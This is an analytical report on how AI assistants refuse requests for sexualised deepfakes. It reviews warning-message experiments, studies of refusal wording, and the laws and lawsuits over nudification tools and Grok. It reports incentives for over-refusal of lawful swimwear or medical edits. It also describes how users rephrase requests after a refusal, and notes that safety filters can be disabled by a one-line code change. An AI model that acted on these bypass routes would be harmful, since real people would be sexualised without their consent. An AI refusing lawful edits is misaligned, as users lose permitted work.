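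The Spec's examples are gentler than that rule requires. In one, a user who taunts another child at school for being gay asks for more ideas. In the approved reply, the assistant declines to write taunts about someone's identity and offers jokes that don't put anyone down, but doesn't mention the effect on the child. In another, a user wants a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. In the approved reply, the assistant declines and offers a letter that doesn't target the neighbour personally. A model trained mainly on such examples may rarely mention the person who would be hurt, even though the rule allows it to.

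Some of the approved alternatives would be harmful if a model applied them to photographs. For example, the approved reply to a request for an explicit story about two people on a train is a milder story, but a milder edit of a colleague's photograph would still be a sexualised deepfake.

The Spec accepts a short refusal, "Sorry, I can't help with that", for someone who wants to multiply a dangerous virus, because their intent is malicious. When a user says they want to shoot someone but doesn't ask for help, the Spec treats the same kind of reply as a minor fault and prefers one that suggests talking to somebody or seeking professional support. An extortionist who wants a deepfake resembles the first user. The Reddit poster who felt suicidal after making images of a woman who had rejected him needs something closer to the second reply. The Spec's guidance on mental health would suit him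 too, since it tells the model to avoid both judging people and "normalizing harmful behavior".

The 2025 Spec discourages quietly returning a different picture from the one the user wanted, because the model should say so when it can't carry out an instruction. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026. OpenAI promises to be open about the important rules behind a model's behaviour, and the reasons for them, in its own consumer products. It encourages other businesses to do the same but doesn't require it, so their apps can still show an unexplained error message.

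*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped most of the Spec's style rules in October 2026. KIberblick adds that style should now depend more on what users prefer. User preference is a sensible guide to the length or tone of an ordinary answer, but a poor guide to whether an assistant should mention the depicted person, since few people who ask for a sexual picture of a colleague want to hear about her objections. But the instruction not to shame users was part of a root-level rule in 2025, so OpenAI evidently didn't regard it as a matter of style.

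The new Spec also gives the model a reason to object for the user's own sake. According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the model should consider how a user might respond to "overlooked consequences, or an opportunity to think more deliberately". The Spec's example is an angry email that the sender might later regret. A pause to think might have helped the Australian man who sent deepfakes to workplace groups in anger. With an extortionist, the model has to rely on its rules against harm.

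## Experiments on warning, explaining and challenging

When an assistant refuses to make a sexualised deepfake, it stops that attempt. The requester might then give up, reword the request or open a nudification site. Challenging him adds something only if it changes what he does next or how he thinks about the woman in the photograph. Nobody appears to have tested this on people asking an assistant for such images. The closest experiments involve people looking for other illicit sexual material. They show that a warning turns some people away, but provide much less evidence that a refusal works better when it includes a challenge.

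### Warnings on a fake pornography site

In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (2022), Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues advertised a fake pornography site on a men's fitness website they had set up in Australia. The fake site offered free access to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. Between August 2019 and March 2020, 528 visitors clicked on an advertisement, unaware that they were in an experiment. Most were probably men aged 18 to 32, because the team had promoted the fitness website to young men on social media.

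A randomisation program sent 102 of the visitors straight to the fake site's front page. The other 426 first saw a warning that it is a crime to share sexual images of people who look under 18. For 249 of them, the warning included a short animation of a man uploading an image and police arresting him. Of the visitors who saw no warning, 60% tried to enter the site, compared with 43% of those who saw only text and 38% of those who also saw the animation. The difference between the two warned groups could be due to chance.

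Half of the warned visitors left at the warning page. Of those who continued, 79% then clicked to enter, compared with 64% of the unwarned visitors who reached the same page. The warning seems to have deterred the least committed visitors.

The fake site resembled sexualised deepfakes in inviting men to expose women they might know. But clicking "enter" differs from uploading a picture, and the warning mentioned only people who look under 18. Prichard and colleagues expect that a warning about the abuse of adults would deter more people from that abuse, but they did not test one. They also had no group that saw an extra page without a warning, so some visitors may have left because of the interruption rather than the message.

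In an earlier trial on the same website, the team used adverts for "barely legal" pornography as a lawful stand-in for CSAM. Of the visitors who received no warning, 73% tried to enter, compared with about 50% of those who saw a message about police monitoring or criminal law.

These drops of roughly 20 percentage points measure the effect of a warning on visitors who could still enter the site and faced no other obstacle. An assistant that refuses has already put an obstacle in place, so the drops do not measure how much a challenge would add to a refusal.

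### The reThink chatbot on Pornhub

Pornhub has used warnings on a much larger scale. From February 2021, people in the UK who entered a search term linked to CSAM saw a message saying that such material is illegal and directing them to Stop It Now, an anonymous service for people worried about their interest in it. In March 2022 the site added a chatbot called reThink, which gave prepared answers and had buttons leading to the same service. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024) assessed the warning and the chatbot in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, using data from Pornhub's owner, Aylo, and two child-protection charities.

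Almost 82% of the 2.2 million sessions that triggered a warning triggered only one. The warning may have deterred further searches, but the evaluation had no unwarned group for comparison, and someone who entered an ambiguous term once might never have repeated it anyway. The data also begin after the warning was introduced, so they cannot show how many searches it prevented.

Comparing periods with and without the chatbot is more useful. The share of searches that triggered a warning was 0.080% in July 2022, when the chatbot was running, and 0.088% in July 2023, when it was switched off for about four weeks. Scanlan and colleagues credit the chatbot with reducing these searches. But Pornhub had also changed the wording of the warning twice in the two months before the chatbot was switched off. And in the four weeks after the chatbot returned, the rate of such searches was not significantly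 different from before its launch, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting effect.

Few people went on to seek help. Pornhub displayed the chatbot about 2.8 million times, which led directly to 490 visits to the Stop It Now website, or about one visit for every 5,700 displays. Some of the typed conversations went badly, and the evaluators recommended a more responsive chatbot that could transfer people to a human adviser.

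People who began a session with a banned search usually stayed on Pornhub and watched about as many videos as other warned users. They could turn to a huge supply of legal pornography. A man who wants a sexual picture of one colleague has no such substitute, so a warning may do less to change his mind.

### Changing the words around a blocked search

Search engines are a closer comparison with refusal, because some already withhold the material and can vary what they tell the user. Google has displayed a box above the results of searches for CSAM since 2013. In most countries, the box mainly explained how to report such material until February 2025, when Google rewrote it to emphasise the consequences of searching and to link to confidential help.

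In *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026) studied the change. Several of the researchers work for Google. They measured how often people searched for such material again in the same session, across 696,653 search sessions in nine countries where the box changed and 371,673 in five countries that had no box before or after. They used the trend in the second group to estimate what would have happened in the first without the new box. The rate of repeat searches was 3.8 percentage points lower than this estimate (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 5.0).

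This is the best evidence that the words accompanying a refusal can affect the next attempt. But the study was not randomised, and news of an arrest in Denmark and a police crackdown in Austria seems to have distorted part of the comparison. Google changed the wording, layout and links at the same time, so the result does not show whether describing the consequences mattered more than offering help. Users clicked a help link in 0.73% of sessions.

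In *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of a warning's wording. They worked with Ahmia, a search engine for the dark web, which people reach through the anonymising network Tor. Ahmia blocks search terms linked to CSAM and shows a page about ReDirection, an anonymous self-help programme. For 70 days in autumn 2025, the team rotated nine versions of that page. On seven of those days, Ahmia chose a version at random for each of 162,873 blocked searches.

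The neutral version only described the programme, and 12.2% of its displays led to a click on a link to help. All eight other versions led to clicks more often. The most successful included the statement that "searching for and viewing sexual images of children adds to that harm". Its odds of a click were 1.76 times those of the neutral version, which works out at nearly 20% of displays. Messages about legal risk or the ease of getting help had a smaller effect, and messages about the searcher's own shame and anxiety had the smallest.

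This partly supports pushback, because the most successful message told people that their own actions were hurting someone. But none of the messages had a detectable effect on the share of searches that Ahmia blocked. The estimates for the messages were all within about 6% of the neutral version, and were uncertain enough that a modest effect in either direction is possible.

In the "barely legal" trial, according to Ó Ciardha and colleagues, messages about harm reduced attempts to enter by less than legal warnings did, and the reduction was not statistically reliable. Some of those messages concerned harm to the viewer, so the comparison is not exact. Messages about harm may therefore be better at directing people to help than at stopping them. The setting could also explain the difference, since Tor users have less reason to fear that the police will trace them.

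People's own accounts of warnings are mixed. *Preventive Pathways* (2026), by Protect Children, a Finnish organisation that took part in the Ahmia experiment, includes a survey of more than 6,000 people who had searched for CSAM. Three in four of those who had seen a warning said they had reflected on or changed their behaviour, though that could include people who only reflected. In *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending*, most of the offenders interviewed had never encountered an online warning, and those who had seen one ignored it. The police had already caught these offenders, so the sample left out anyone a warning had stopped.

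### Persuading people about deepfakes

Researchers at University College Cork (UCC) have tested an online educational tool that aims to reduce the viewing, sharing and making of sexualised deepfakes. The tool, described in UCC's *World-first tool reduces harmful engagement with AI-generated explicit images* (2026), takes about ten minutes. It uses three short scenarios to build empathy for victims and correct myths, such as the idea that the images are harmless because they are not real.

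In three experiments with 1,628 people in total, the tool weakened belief in these myths. It also partly reduced people's stated intentions to watch, share or make the images. Intentions to watch were still lower at follow-ups between a week and a month later.

These results are encouraging because an assistant's challenge would contain much the same message. But the participants had agreed to take part, whereas someone asking an assistant for a deepfake can leave after reading one sentence. People may also say they will avoid such images and then make them anyway.

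Some evidence supports addressing the excuses people make. Scimex's *Attitudes, not personality, may drive deepfake pornography creation* reports on a survey of 213 heterosexual men, in which those who minimised or excused harmful behaviour were more likely to say they would make sexual deepfakes in fictional scenarios. Traits such as narcissism were not linked to their answers. The survey cannot show that correcting the excuses would change the behaviour, because a man may adopt them when he already wants the images.

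A conversation with a chatbot can change someone's opinions, but that does not show that an assistant could deter someone from making a deepfake. People can change their minds about a question without giving up anything they wanted, whereas a requester would have to give up a particular picture that he wants and has just failed to get. Opinion may also not be the main obstacle to deterring people, since 92% of people in the British survey already agreed that sexual deepfakes are harmful.

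### How people react to being refused

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, 480 people in the United States imagined having either an innocent or a harmful motive for a request and rated a chatbot's replies, giving 3,840 ratings in all. They rated bare refusals worst, and somewhat preferred refusals that gave a reason, especially on openness, and refusals that offered safer information. They liked full compliance best, even when their imagined motive was harmful.

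Explanations may also lose their value with repetition. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people a series of 18 replies from an AI system. Adding a reason made people more satisfied with refusals when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. The reason given was always missing or conflicting information, so the refusals never implied that the user had asked for something wrong.

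There is less evidence on moral refusals. Nahar and colleagues cite a study by Pasch, which found that users rated refusals on ethical grounds much less favourably than standard responses. This finding does not show whether refusing with a moral reason is worse than refusing without a reason.

In the 16 models that Li and colleagues studied, 70% of refusals appealed to ethics and 23% gave no reason. Models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, but by early 2026 the figure had fallen to 4% or less. Li and colleagues suspect that moral criticism can shame or provoke users, or lead them to rephrase the request, but they could not test this because they analysed only the models' replies.

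Low ratings are not a good reason to avoid challenging someone. A man who wants a sexual picture of a colleague will probably dislike any refusal, and the assistant does not need to satisfy him. His annoyance matters if it makes him try harder, but none of these experiments tracked whether people tried again.

### Four replies to one request

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a colleague in office clothes and asks the assistant to put her in lingerie. He does not mention whether she has agreed. The assistant could refuse in any of these ways:

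| Type of reply | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "I can't help with that." |
| Refusal with a reason | "I don't make sexualised images of real people, because I can't check that they've agreed." |
| Challenge | "I won't make this. Nothing here suggests that your colleague has agreed, and people who discover pictures like this often feel betrayed and afraid that they will spread. How would she feel if she saw this request?" |
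| Refusal with a pointer to help | "I don't make sexualised images of real people. If you're worried about your sexual behaviour online, a confidential service can help." |

An assistant that refuses without explanation accuses nobody and gives the user nothing to argue with. But he may mistake the refusal for a technical fault and try again, particularly if the assistant has just edited another photograph for him. An innocent user also won't know what went wrong.

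Giving a reason makes the rule clear without guessing at the user's motive. The main risk is that he will try to supply whatever seems to be missing. If told only that the colleague had not agreed, he could claim that she had. The wording in the table avoids this by making clear that the assistant cannot check such a claim.

Several of the Australian makers said that deepfakes in general are harmful but theirs was not, and the challenge addresses this excuse by asking the user to think about a particular woman. It may work best on someone acting from curiosity or to amuse his friends. It is likely to fail with an extortionist, and could even encourage someone who wants revenge by confirming that the picture would hurt her.

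A link to help could be valuable to someone who feels unable to stop, like the Reddit poster who described himself as addicted to making sexual images of his friends. The Ahmia results suggest that some people will follow such a link, although the rates on Google and Pornhub were far lower. To a user who made the request as a joke, the offer of help may sound like a diagnosis. Li and colleagues found that some refusals that seemed caring implied that the user was mentally ill, and they argue that this can be as judgemental as open criticism.

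The assistant could also combine the replies by giving the reason and adding one sentence about the effect on people who discover such pictures, without asking the user to defend himself. This would keep most of the information in the challenge and leave out the part most likely to start an argument.

### The case for challenging

One argument for challenging the request is that an assistant might be the first to tell the requester that the picture would hurt somebody. The Australian makers' friends seldom objected, and some admired the results. If the assistant cites only company policy when it refuses, the requester might think the rule exists to protect the company.

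*Let Them Down Easy!* offers some indirect support. The type of reply strongly predicted what participants considered ethically appropriate, even after the researchers accounted for the motive each participant had imagined. This suggests that people take cues from an assistant about what is acceptable. But participants gave their ratings straight after each reply, so the results do not show a lasting change.

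Deterrence is a weaker argument on the present evidence. The Google study makes it plausible that better wording would reduce repeat attempts, but the Ahmia experiment found no such effect, and neither study was about deepfakes. Even a small effect might be worthwhile for a company that handles thousands of these requests, since one more sentence takes almost no effort to add.

The argument that the assistant should speak up for the absent person depends less on results. The colleague cannot object, and a reply that mentions her at least treats her as someone with a stake in the decision. The assistant does not know what she thinks and should not invent feelings for her, but it can accurately describe what people in her position have reported. Her stake is a reason to mention her briefly, but a lecture would do nothing more for her.

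### The case against

The most serious objection is that the accusation may be false. In the earlier example of a filter, where 3% of requests were abusive, about 40% of accusations would be false. Such mistakes should be less common when a user asks for lingerie on a named colleague than when a user asks for a shorter skirt, so the strength of the reply should depend on how clearly abusive the request is.

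Some people also find challenges paternalistic, because they think software should either perform a task or decline it, without commenting on their character. This objection has some merit when an adult's choice affects only that adult, but much less when the user wants to sexualise somebody else, because the assistant is then defending that person's interests rather than telling the user how to live. OpenAI's instruction not to shame users still allows an assistant to challenge such a request.

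Resentment is a practical risk. A user who feels judged may argue, switch to a less restrictive tool or become more determined.

A challenge can also teach users how to rephrase. If the assistant explains that it objected because the woman is a colleague, the next request may leave that out. If it objects specifically to lingerie, the user may ask for swimwear. The assistant can reveal less by saying that it will not sexualise a real person, without naming the detail that prompted the objection.

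These effects could outweigh any deterrence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people receive a bare refusal, 300 try again and 5% of those succeed, producing 15 images. A challenge might reduce the number who try again to 250, but if it also taught them what to hide and raised their success rate to 8%, they would obtain 20 images. The challenge would lead to fewer images than the bare refusal only if the success rate stayed below 6%. A company comparing refusals would therefore need to count the images people eventually obtain, as well as how many people try again.

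### When the photograph may show the user

A woman might upload a picture of herself and ask to see how she would look in lingerie before buying it. The assistant cannot tell her request from an impostor's. If it describes the harm she would do to the woman in the picture, the warning will seem absurd and may embarrass her.

In the Grok cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, users rarely claimed to be the person shown, but such claims may be more common on a private assistant, where nobody else sees the result.

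Refusing with a reason is the best default here, provided the assistant makes clear that the limit is its own. It could explain that it does not make these edits for anyone because it cannot confirm who is in a photograph. It could then offer to show the lingerie on a mannequin or describe how different cuts fit. A service with a reliable identity check could make the picture for an adult who passes it.

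Asking "Is this you?" would be gentler than refusing, but the assistant could not rely on the answer, because abusive requesters would soon learn to say yes if that were enough to get the picture. The question is useful only for choosing the tone of the reply or directing the user to an identity check.

Other requests are ambiguous because the edit has an ordinary purpose. A swimwear shop may want to change the colour of a bikini on its own model, and a theatre company may want to try a revealing costume on an actor's publicity photograph. The assistant should not challenge either of them just because of the clothing. It can make the colour change, which does not sexualise the model any further, and decline the costume edit unless it can confirm the actor's consent.

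A challenge is easiest to justify when the user makes the problem clear himself. If he writes that the woman would be furious, or that he wants to embarrass her at work, the assistant can respond to that without guessing. The same applies if he keeps uploading photographs of one colleague after several refusals. By then he has heard the reason, and the company may need to restrict his account, as it would for the repeat requesters on X.

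## Laws and official findings on the makers of AI tools

Since 2 December 2026, EU law has banned companies from supplying an AI system that readily makes sexualised deepfakes and lacks adequate safeguards against them. Earlier laws mostly apply to people who make, request or share the images, and to platforms that host them. Those laws left developers largely free to decide whether an assistant should refuse such requests.

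### People who share the images

Bailie (2026) found that more places punish sharing a sexualised deepfake than making one, although the number that punish making one is growing. The paper, *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, compares different countries' laws for the Northern Ireland Assembly.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became US law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent. It covers AI-made images that a reasonable viewer could not tell from real ones. The offence does not include making such an image and keeping it private.

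The table gives examples from Bailie's comparison, all for images of adults.

| Place | What the offence covers | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Publishing or threatening to publish | 2 years |
| Canada | Distributing, and in some circumstances threatening to | 10 years |
| Australia (federal) | Transmitting | 6 years, or 7 if the offender also made or altered the image |
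| Victoria, Australia | Producing, distributing or threatening to distribute | 3 years |
| Netherlands | Producing or possessing | 1 year |
| Florida | Generating or soliciting | 5 years |
| South Korea | Making | 7 years |
| South Korea | Possessing, buying, saving or watching | 3 years |

The maximum sentence for watching a sexual deepfake in South Korea is longer than the maximum for publishing one under American federal law. Maximum sentences are a poor guide to how often anyone goes to prison, but they show how differently lawmakers rank these acts.

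Lawmakers also disagree about which pictures the law should cover. In April 2026, Canadian legislators widened a bill on intimate images to include AI-made and "nearly nude" ones. They voted down a proposal to also cover sexualised or humiliating pictures, such as someone in a transparent swimsuit or covered in bruises. Users had asked Grok for pictures of both kinds.

### People who make or request them

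Bailie explains that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime in England and Wales to deliberately make or solicit an intimate image of another person without their consent, unless the accused reasonably believed the person had consented. The offences took effect in early 2026. Only magistrates' courts can try them, which places them among the less serious crimes, but prosecutors do not have to prove a motive.

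English law treats making a sexualised deepfake without consent as wrong in itself, whatever the maker plans to do with it. A man who asks an assistant for a nude picture of his colleague and promises never to share it is asking for help with a crime, unless he reasonably believes she has agreed. The law also counts breasts, buttocks and genitals as exposed when only underwear covers them, so an edit that puts her in lingerie could be an offence too.

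American federal law still has no equivalent offence for images of adults. The DEFIANCE Act would let the people depicted sue anyone who shares or solicits the images, or who makes them intending to share them. It would not cover someone who makes an image purely for himself. The Senate passed the bill in January 2026 and sent it to the House of Representatives.

Enforcing these offences depends on somebody finding the image and reporting it. They may deter people who know about them, but the police will rarely hear of a picture that stays on one person's computer.

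### Platforms that host them

Since 19 May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms that publish users' content to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces these duties.

The duty applies to X but not to an ordinary private chatbot, which does not publish its users' pictures. It also begins only after the depicted person has found the image, when many people may already have seen it. The study of deepfake forums found no fall in activity after the House passed the Act, but its data ended months before the removal duty began.

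British and EU law require platforms to act before anyone complains. In September 2026 the British regulator, Ofcom (2026), warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes spreading. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify, analyse and reduce the risks their services create.

### Companies that supply the tools

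Britain has also created offences aimed at nudification tools, in sections 66I to 66L of the Sexual Offences Act 2003. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) introduces police guidance on the offences. The Home Office describes the targets as nudification tools, which suggests that the offences are narrower than the EU's ban.

Minnesota's ban on apps and websites that let users make non-consensual sexual images applies from 1 August 2026. Companies risk fines of up to $500,000, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026).

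xAI sued to stop the law. A judge asked why the company had waited three months if the matter was so urgent, as Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) reports. Techdirt had little sympathy for xAI but agreed that the law had real problems, because its wording was not narrow enough. On 4 September, District Judge Donovan Frank refused to block it, even though the US Justice Department had supported xAI, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). A court can refuse to suspend a law without deciding whether it is constitutional, so the ruling may not settle the question of free speech.

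### What the EU ban covers

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans practices that legislators consider too harmful. In July 2026, EU institutions agreed to ban more practices and gave companies until 2 December to adapt (Köver, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*).

Jarovsky (2026) quotes the two additions to Article 5(1) of the AI Act in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Point (ba) bans AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of that person in "sexually explicit activities", without their consent. Point (bb) bans systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

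The Act then limits who can break these bans. A provider, meaning a company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name, does so in either of two cases:

1. The system's intended purpose is to make the forbidden material.
2. The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system, users can obtain it without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

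A nudification site falls under the first case. The second can apply to a general assistant, even if its developer never wanted it used this way. A photo-editing app built on another company's model is a system in its own right, so its owner cannot assume that the model's developer has dealt with the problem.

A deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system, breaks the ban only if it uses the system for the purpose of making such material. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional reasons. A man who uses AI at home to make such a picture of a colleague would therefore fall under his country's criminal law instead.

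### Which pictures fall outside it

*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces the legislators' explanations for these changes. Recitals aren't binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret a law. These recitals define intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae.

The ban does not cover partly nude pictures that show no intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. It would usually not cover an edit that puts a colleague in a bikini or removes a woman's hijab. It would often not cover lingerie either, though English criminal law may. More than half of the Grok conversations that researchers confirmed as abusive in February and March did not involve removing clothes or increasing nudity. Some pictures from those conversations may still have shown intimate parts or sexual activity, but the ban probably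 misses many of the images that caused the outcry over Grok.

The rule also covers only realistic depictions, meaning that the face, voice or body looks or sounds credible. A believable body counts even in an absurd setting. The rule does not cover pictures of invented adults or cartoons, so an assistant could draw a crude caricature of a politician without breaking it. The recitals make no exception for labelled fakes, so writing "AI-generated" across a realistic nude would not make it lawful.

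Editing an already intimate picture breaks the ban only if the edit exposes more of the intimate parts or changes the sexual activity shown. Brightening a real nude photograph is therefore allowed. Sharpening a blurred face in such a photograph is probably allowed too, even though it could let strangers identify the person.

### What counts as consent

Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and it must cover the generation or manipulation in question. Agreeing to pose for a photograph or accepting a website's terms and conditions would not meet this standard. Nor would a requester ticking a box to confirm that someone else has agreed, which is roughly what some nudification sites offer.

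Under the recitals, a service designed to make intimate images should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. A performer could therefore make AI versions of her own scenes with a service that verifies her identity. The service must also comply with EU data protection law when it collects that proof, which may be difficult because an identity check can involve a photograph of the user's face.

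An ordinary assistant has no such proof. But under the recitals, only a service intended to make such images needs a consent system, so a general assistant can comply by refusing every request for them.

### How refusal becomes a legal condition

The recitals list measures that a provider could use to prevent the forbidden images, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and pictures, restricting use, and detecting abuse. The law does not require any particular measure, but the provider needs some combination that works. For example, a provider could train its model to refuse, or use a separate filter to block forbidden images that the model does not refuse to make.

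Measures are adequate if they match the "state of the art" and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce the chance of producing them. They must also withstand foreseeable attempts to bypass them, and the provider must fix any bypass that users find. A company that learned of a bypass from a journalist and did not fix it would therefore have a much weaker defence than one that had failed to spot it.

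Before December, a developer in the EU could decide whether its assistant refused requests for sexualised deepfakes, subject to other laws. It now risks losing the right to sell the assistant there if the assistant repeatedly undresses people in photographs and adequate safeguards would have prevented it. This also weakens the excuse that someone else would make the picture, because competitors in the EU face the same rule.

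The ban does not require companies to have their assistants challenge the requester. An unexplained error message satisfies it as well as a reply that describes the harm to the person depicted. The ban also seems not to cover a chatbot that names a nudification site but makes no images itself, although tests found that several assistants would give this kind of help.

Companies have a reason to refuse too much, because they can be fined if forbidden images get through, while Article 5 sets no penalty for blocking a swimwear shop or a medical illustration. The recitals describe clothing try-on and medical uses as lawful, and they permit exceptional medical use in an emergency when a patient cannot consent. This protects companies that offer those services but does not require any company to offer them.

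### Open-weight models that others have altered

In April 2026, while legislators were still working on the ban, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch argued in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* that developers who take reasonable precautions should not be liable when others misuse their systems. Köver also reports a worry that strict liability would paralyse open research and leave the market to a few large companies.

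The final text reflects part of this argument. Providers have to take corrective measures only if these are reasonable given the system and how they released it. According to Köver, someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, has created a new system and is liable for it.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the change is easy to make. If a user can switch off a safety filter by editing one line of code, a regulator might decide that this is not a "significant technical modification" and hold the original developer responsible along with the user. Training an add-on to reproduce one woman's face takes more work, but some hobbyists have needed only 20 photographs. The developer's best protection is probably to make the model itself bad at producing nudity, since that is harder to undo than a filter.

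### Fines and enforcers

A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky points out that for small and medium-sized businesses, including start-ups, the limit is the lower of the two.

| Company | Annual turnover | 7% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | €10 billion | €700 million | €700 million |
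| Small nudification business | €2 million | €140,000 | €140,000 |

The turnover figures are invented. The rule protects small firms from ruin, but it also means that a business built entirely on abuse could face a fairly small fine. The order to leave the market may matter more to such a business, provided the authorities can find it.

National authorities share enforcement with the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The recitals give the AI Office exclusive powers, with some exceptions, when the same company or group develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all fit that description, so the AI Office would normally supervise the assistants that most people use. Köver describes enforcement as mainly national, with the AI Office coordinating, which is broadly right for small nudification sites but not for these assistants.

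Germany's national authority is the Bundesnetzagentur, which also regulates telecommunications. It has received more than 40 new posts for its AI duties, according to a newspaper report that Köver cites. The staff must cover far more than deepfakes, and many nudification sites operate from outside the EU or have hidden owners.

People can complain to these authorities or go to court themselves, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. On the day the ban began, the Commission also used the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. Those companies may be easier to regulate than the apps' sellers because they have offices and assets in Europe.

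### What remains vague

Nobody yet knows how reliable a safeguard must be. In OpenAI's own tests, about 0.5% to 1% of difficult sexual prompts still produced a forbidden image. A regulator might accept that rate, or might object that at 1%, a million such attempts would produce 10,000 forbidden images.

The "state of the art" standard also changes over time. If most companies have weak filters, a weak filter may meet it, but one company's improvement could make its rivals' safeguards inadequate. "Reproducible" is also hard to apply, because repeated tests of the same chatbot often give different answers. The law does not specify how many attempts must succeed before the outcome counts as reproducible.

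Clothing will cause disputes too. A transparent dress that clearly shows a woman's breasts arguably exposes them, while a wet or tight one may only suggest them. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, argues that legislators rushed the bans and used the wrong procedure, since the Act already had one for reviewing Article 5. That haste may explain some of the vagueness. But a precise technical standard would have dated quickly and shown companies the minimum they had to do.

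### Official investigations of Grok

The January surge on X came before the EU's new ban, so regulators have had to judge it under older laws. Some governments acted before investigating. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January and restored access by the beginning of February. Malaysia and the Philippines restored it after Musk's companies made changes or promises.

Canada's Privacy Commissioner found in June 2026 that Grok's image generation had broken Canadian privacy law. Privacy law could fill part of the gap in the EU ban, because a photograph of someone is personal information whether or not the edited version shows intimate parts. But Canada's federal privacy law has traditionally given the Commissioner no power to fine companies, so the finding may have more influence than direct effect. British and Irish data protection regulators had opened their own investigations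 in February.

Ofcom began investigating X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. By October it was deciding whether X had met its duties to protect people in Britain from illegal content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom had found that some users could see pornography without verifying their age. X then changed its systems, so Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and how X handles reports and complaints.

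That investigation concerns X as a platform. Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate how the separate Grok service creates illegal images, because the Act does not cover every kind of chatbot. The case is therefore more about what X did about pictures on its network than about whether Grok should have refused to make them.

The European Commission began investigating X under the Digital Services Act in January and had not reached a decision by 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026) published *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok in any of the three annual risk reports it had produced under the Act. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok in the reports because it is either part of X or closely related to it.

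If the Commission accepts this, a platform could no longer leave an assistant out of its risk assessment by treating it as a separate product. Vergnolle also doubts that Europe needs more rules when it has not enforced the ones it has. The delay supports that criticism. But the older law could not have replaced the new ban, because it covers large platforms and many nudification sites operate outside them.

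French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices in February as part of a criminal investigation that includes sexual deepfakes. Musk did not attend the April hearing to which they had summoned him.

### Lawsuits over Grok

Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York on 15 January. She said Grok users had made sexualised images of her, including one based on a photograph taken when she was a child. In March, three teenagers from Tennessee sued in California over sexual images that a Grok user had made from their pictures without their knowledge. They want damages and an immediate order to stop Grok producing such images. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, sued in June for misuse of private information. Oregon and Virginia brought their cases in November.

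Courts have so far had to settle procedural questions before reaching the main ones. Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports that a federal judge in California allowed a group of women to sue under pseudonyms because their fear of retaliation was reasonable. xAI had wanted them to reveal their names. Naming someone who is suing over a sexual image could attract new viewers to it.

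A California federal judge refused to pause a proposed class action by women depicted in Grok's images or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. A class action lets a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, which suits these cases because many of those depicted could not afford to sue alone.

Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes another proposed class action, which accuses xAI of knowingly letting Grok make abusive images and then using them to train it further. The plaintiffs have not yet proved this. If it is true, xAI would find it harder to present the images as accidents.

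xAI has also tried to place the blame elsewhere by suing a user over abuse images made with Grok, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). A court could find both the user and the company liable, so winning that case would not necessarily help xAI in the others.

### Whether US platform immunity covers Grok's images

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user uploads a deepfake to a social network, this usually stops the depicted person from suing the network over it. The protection does not cover federal crimes.

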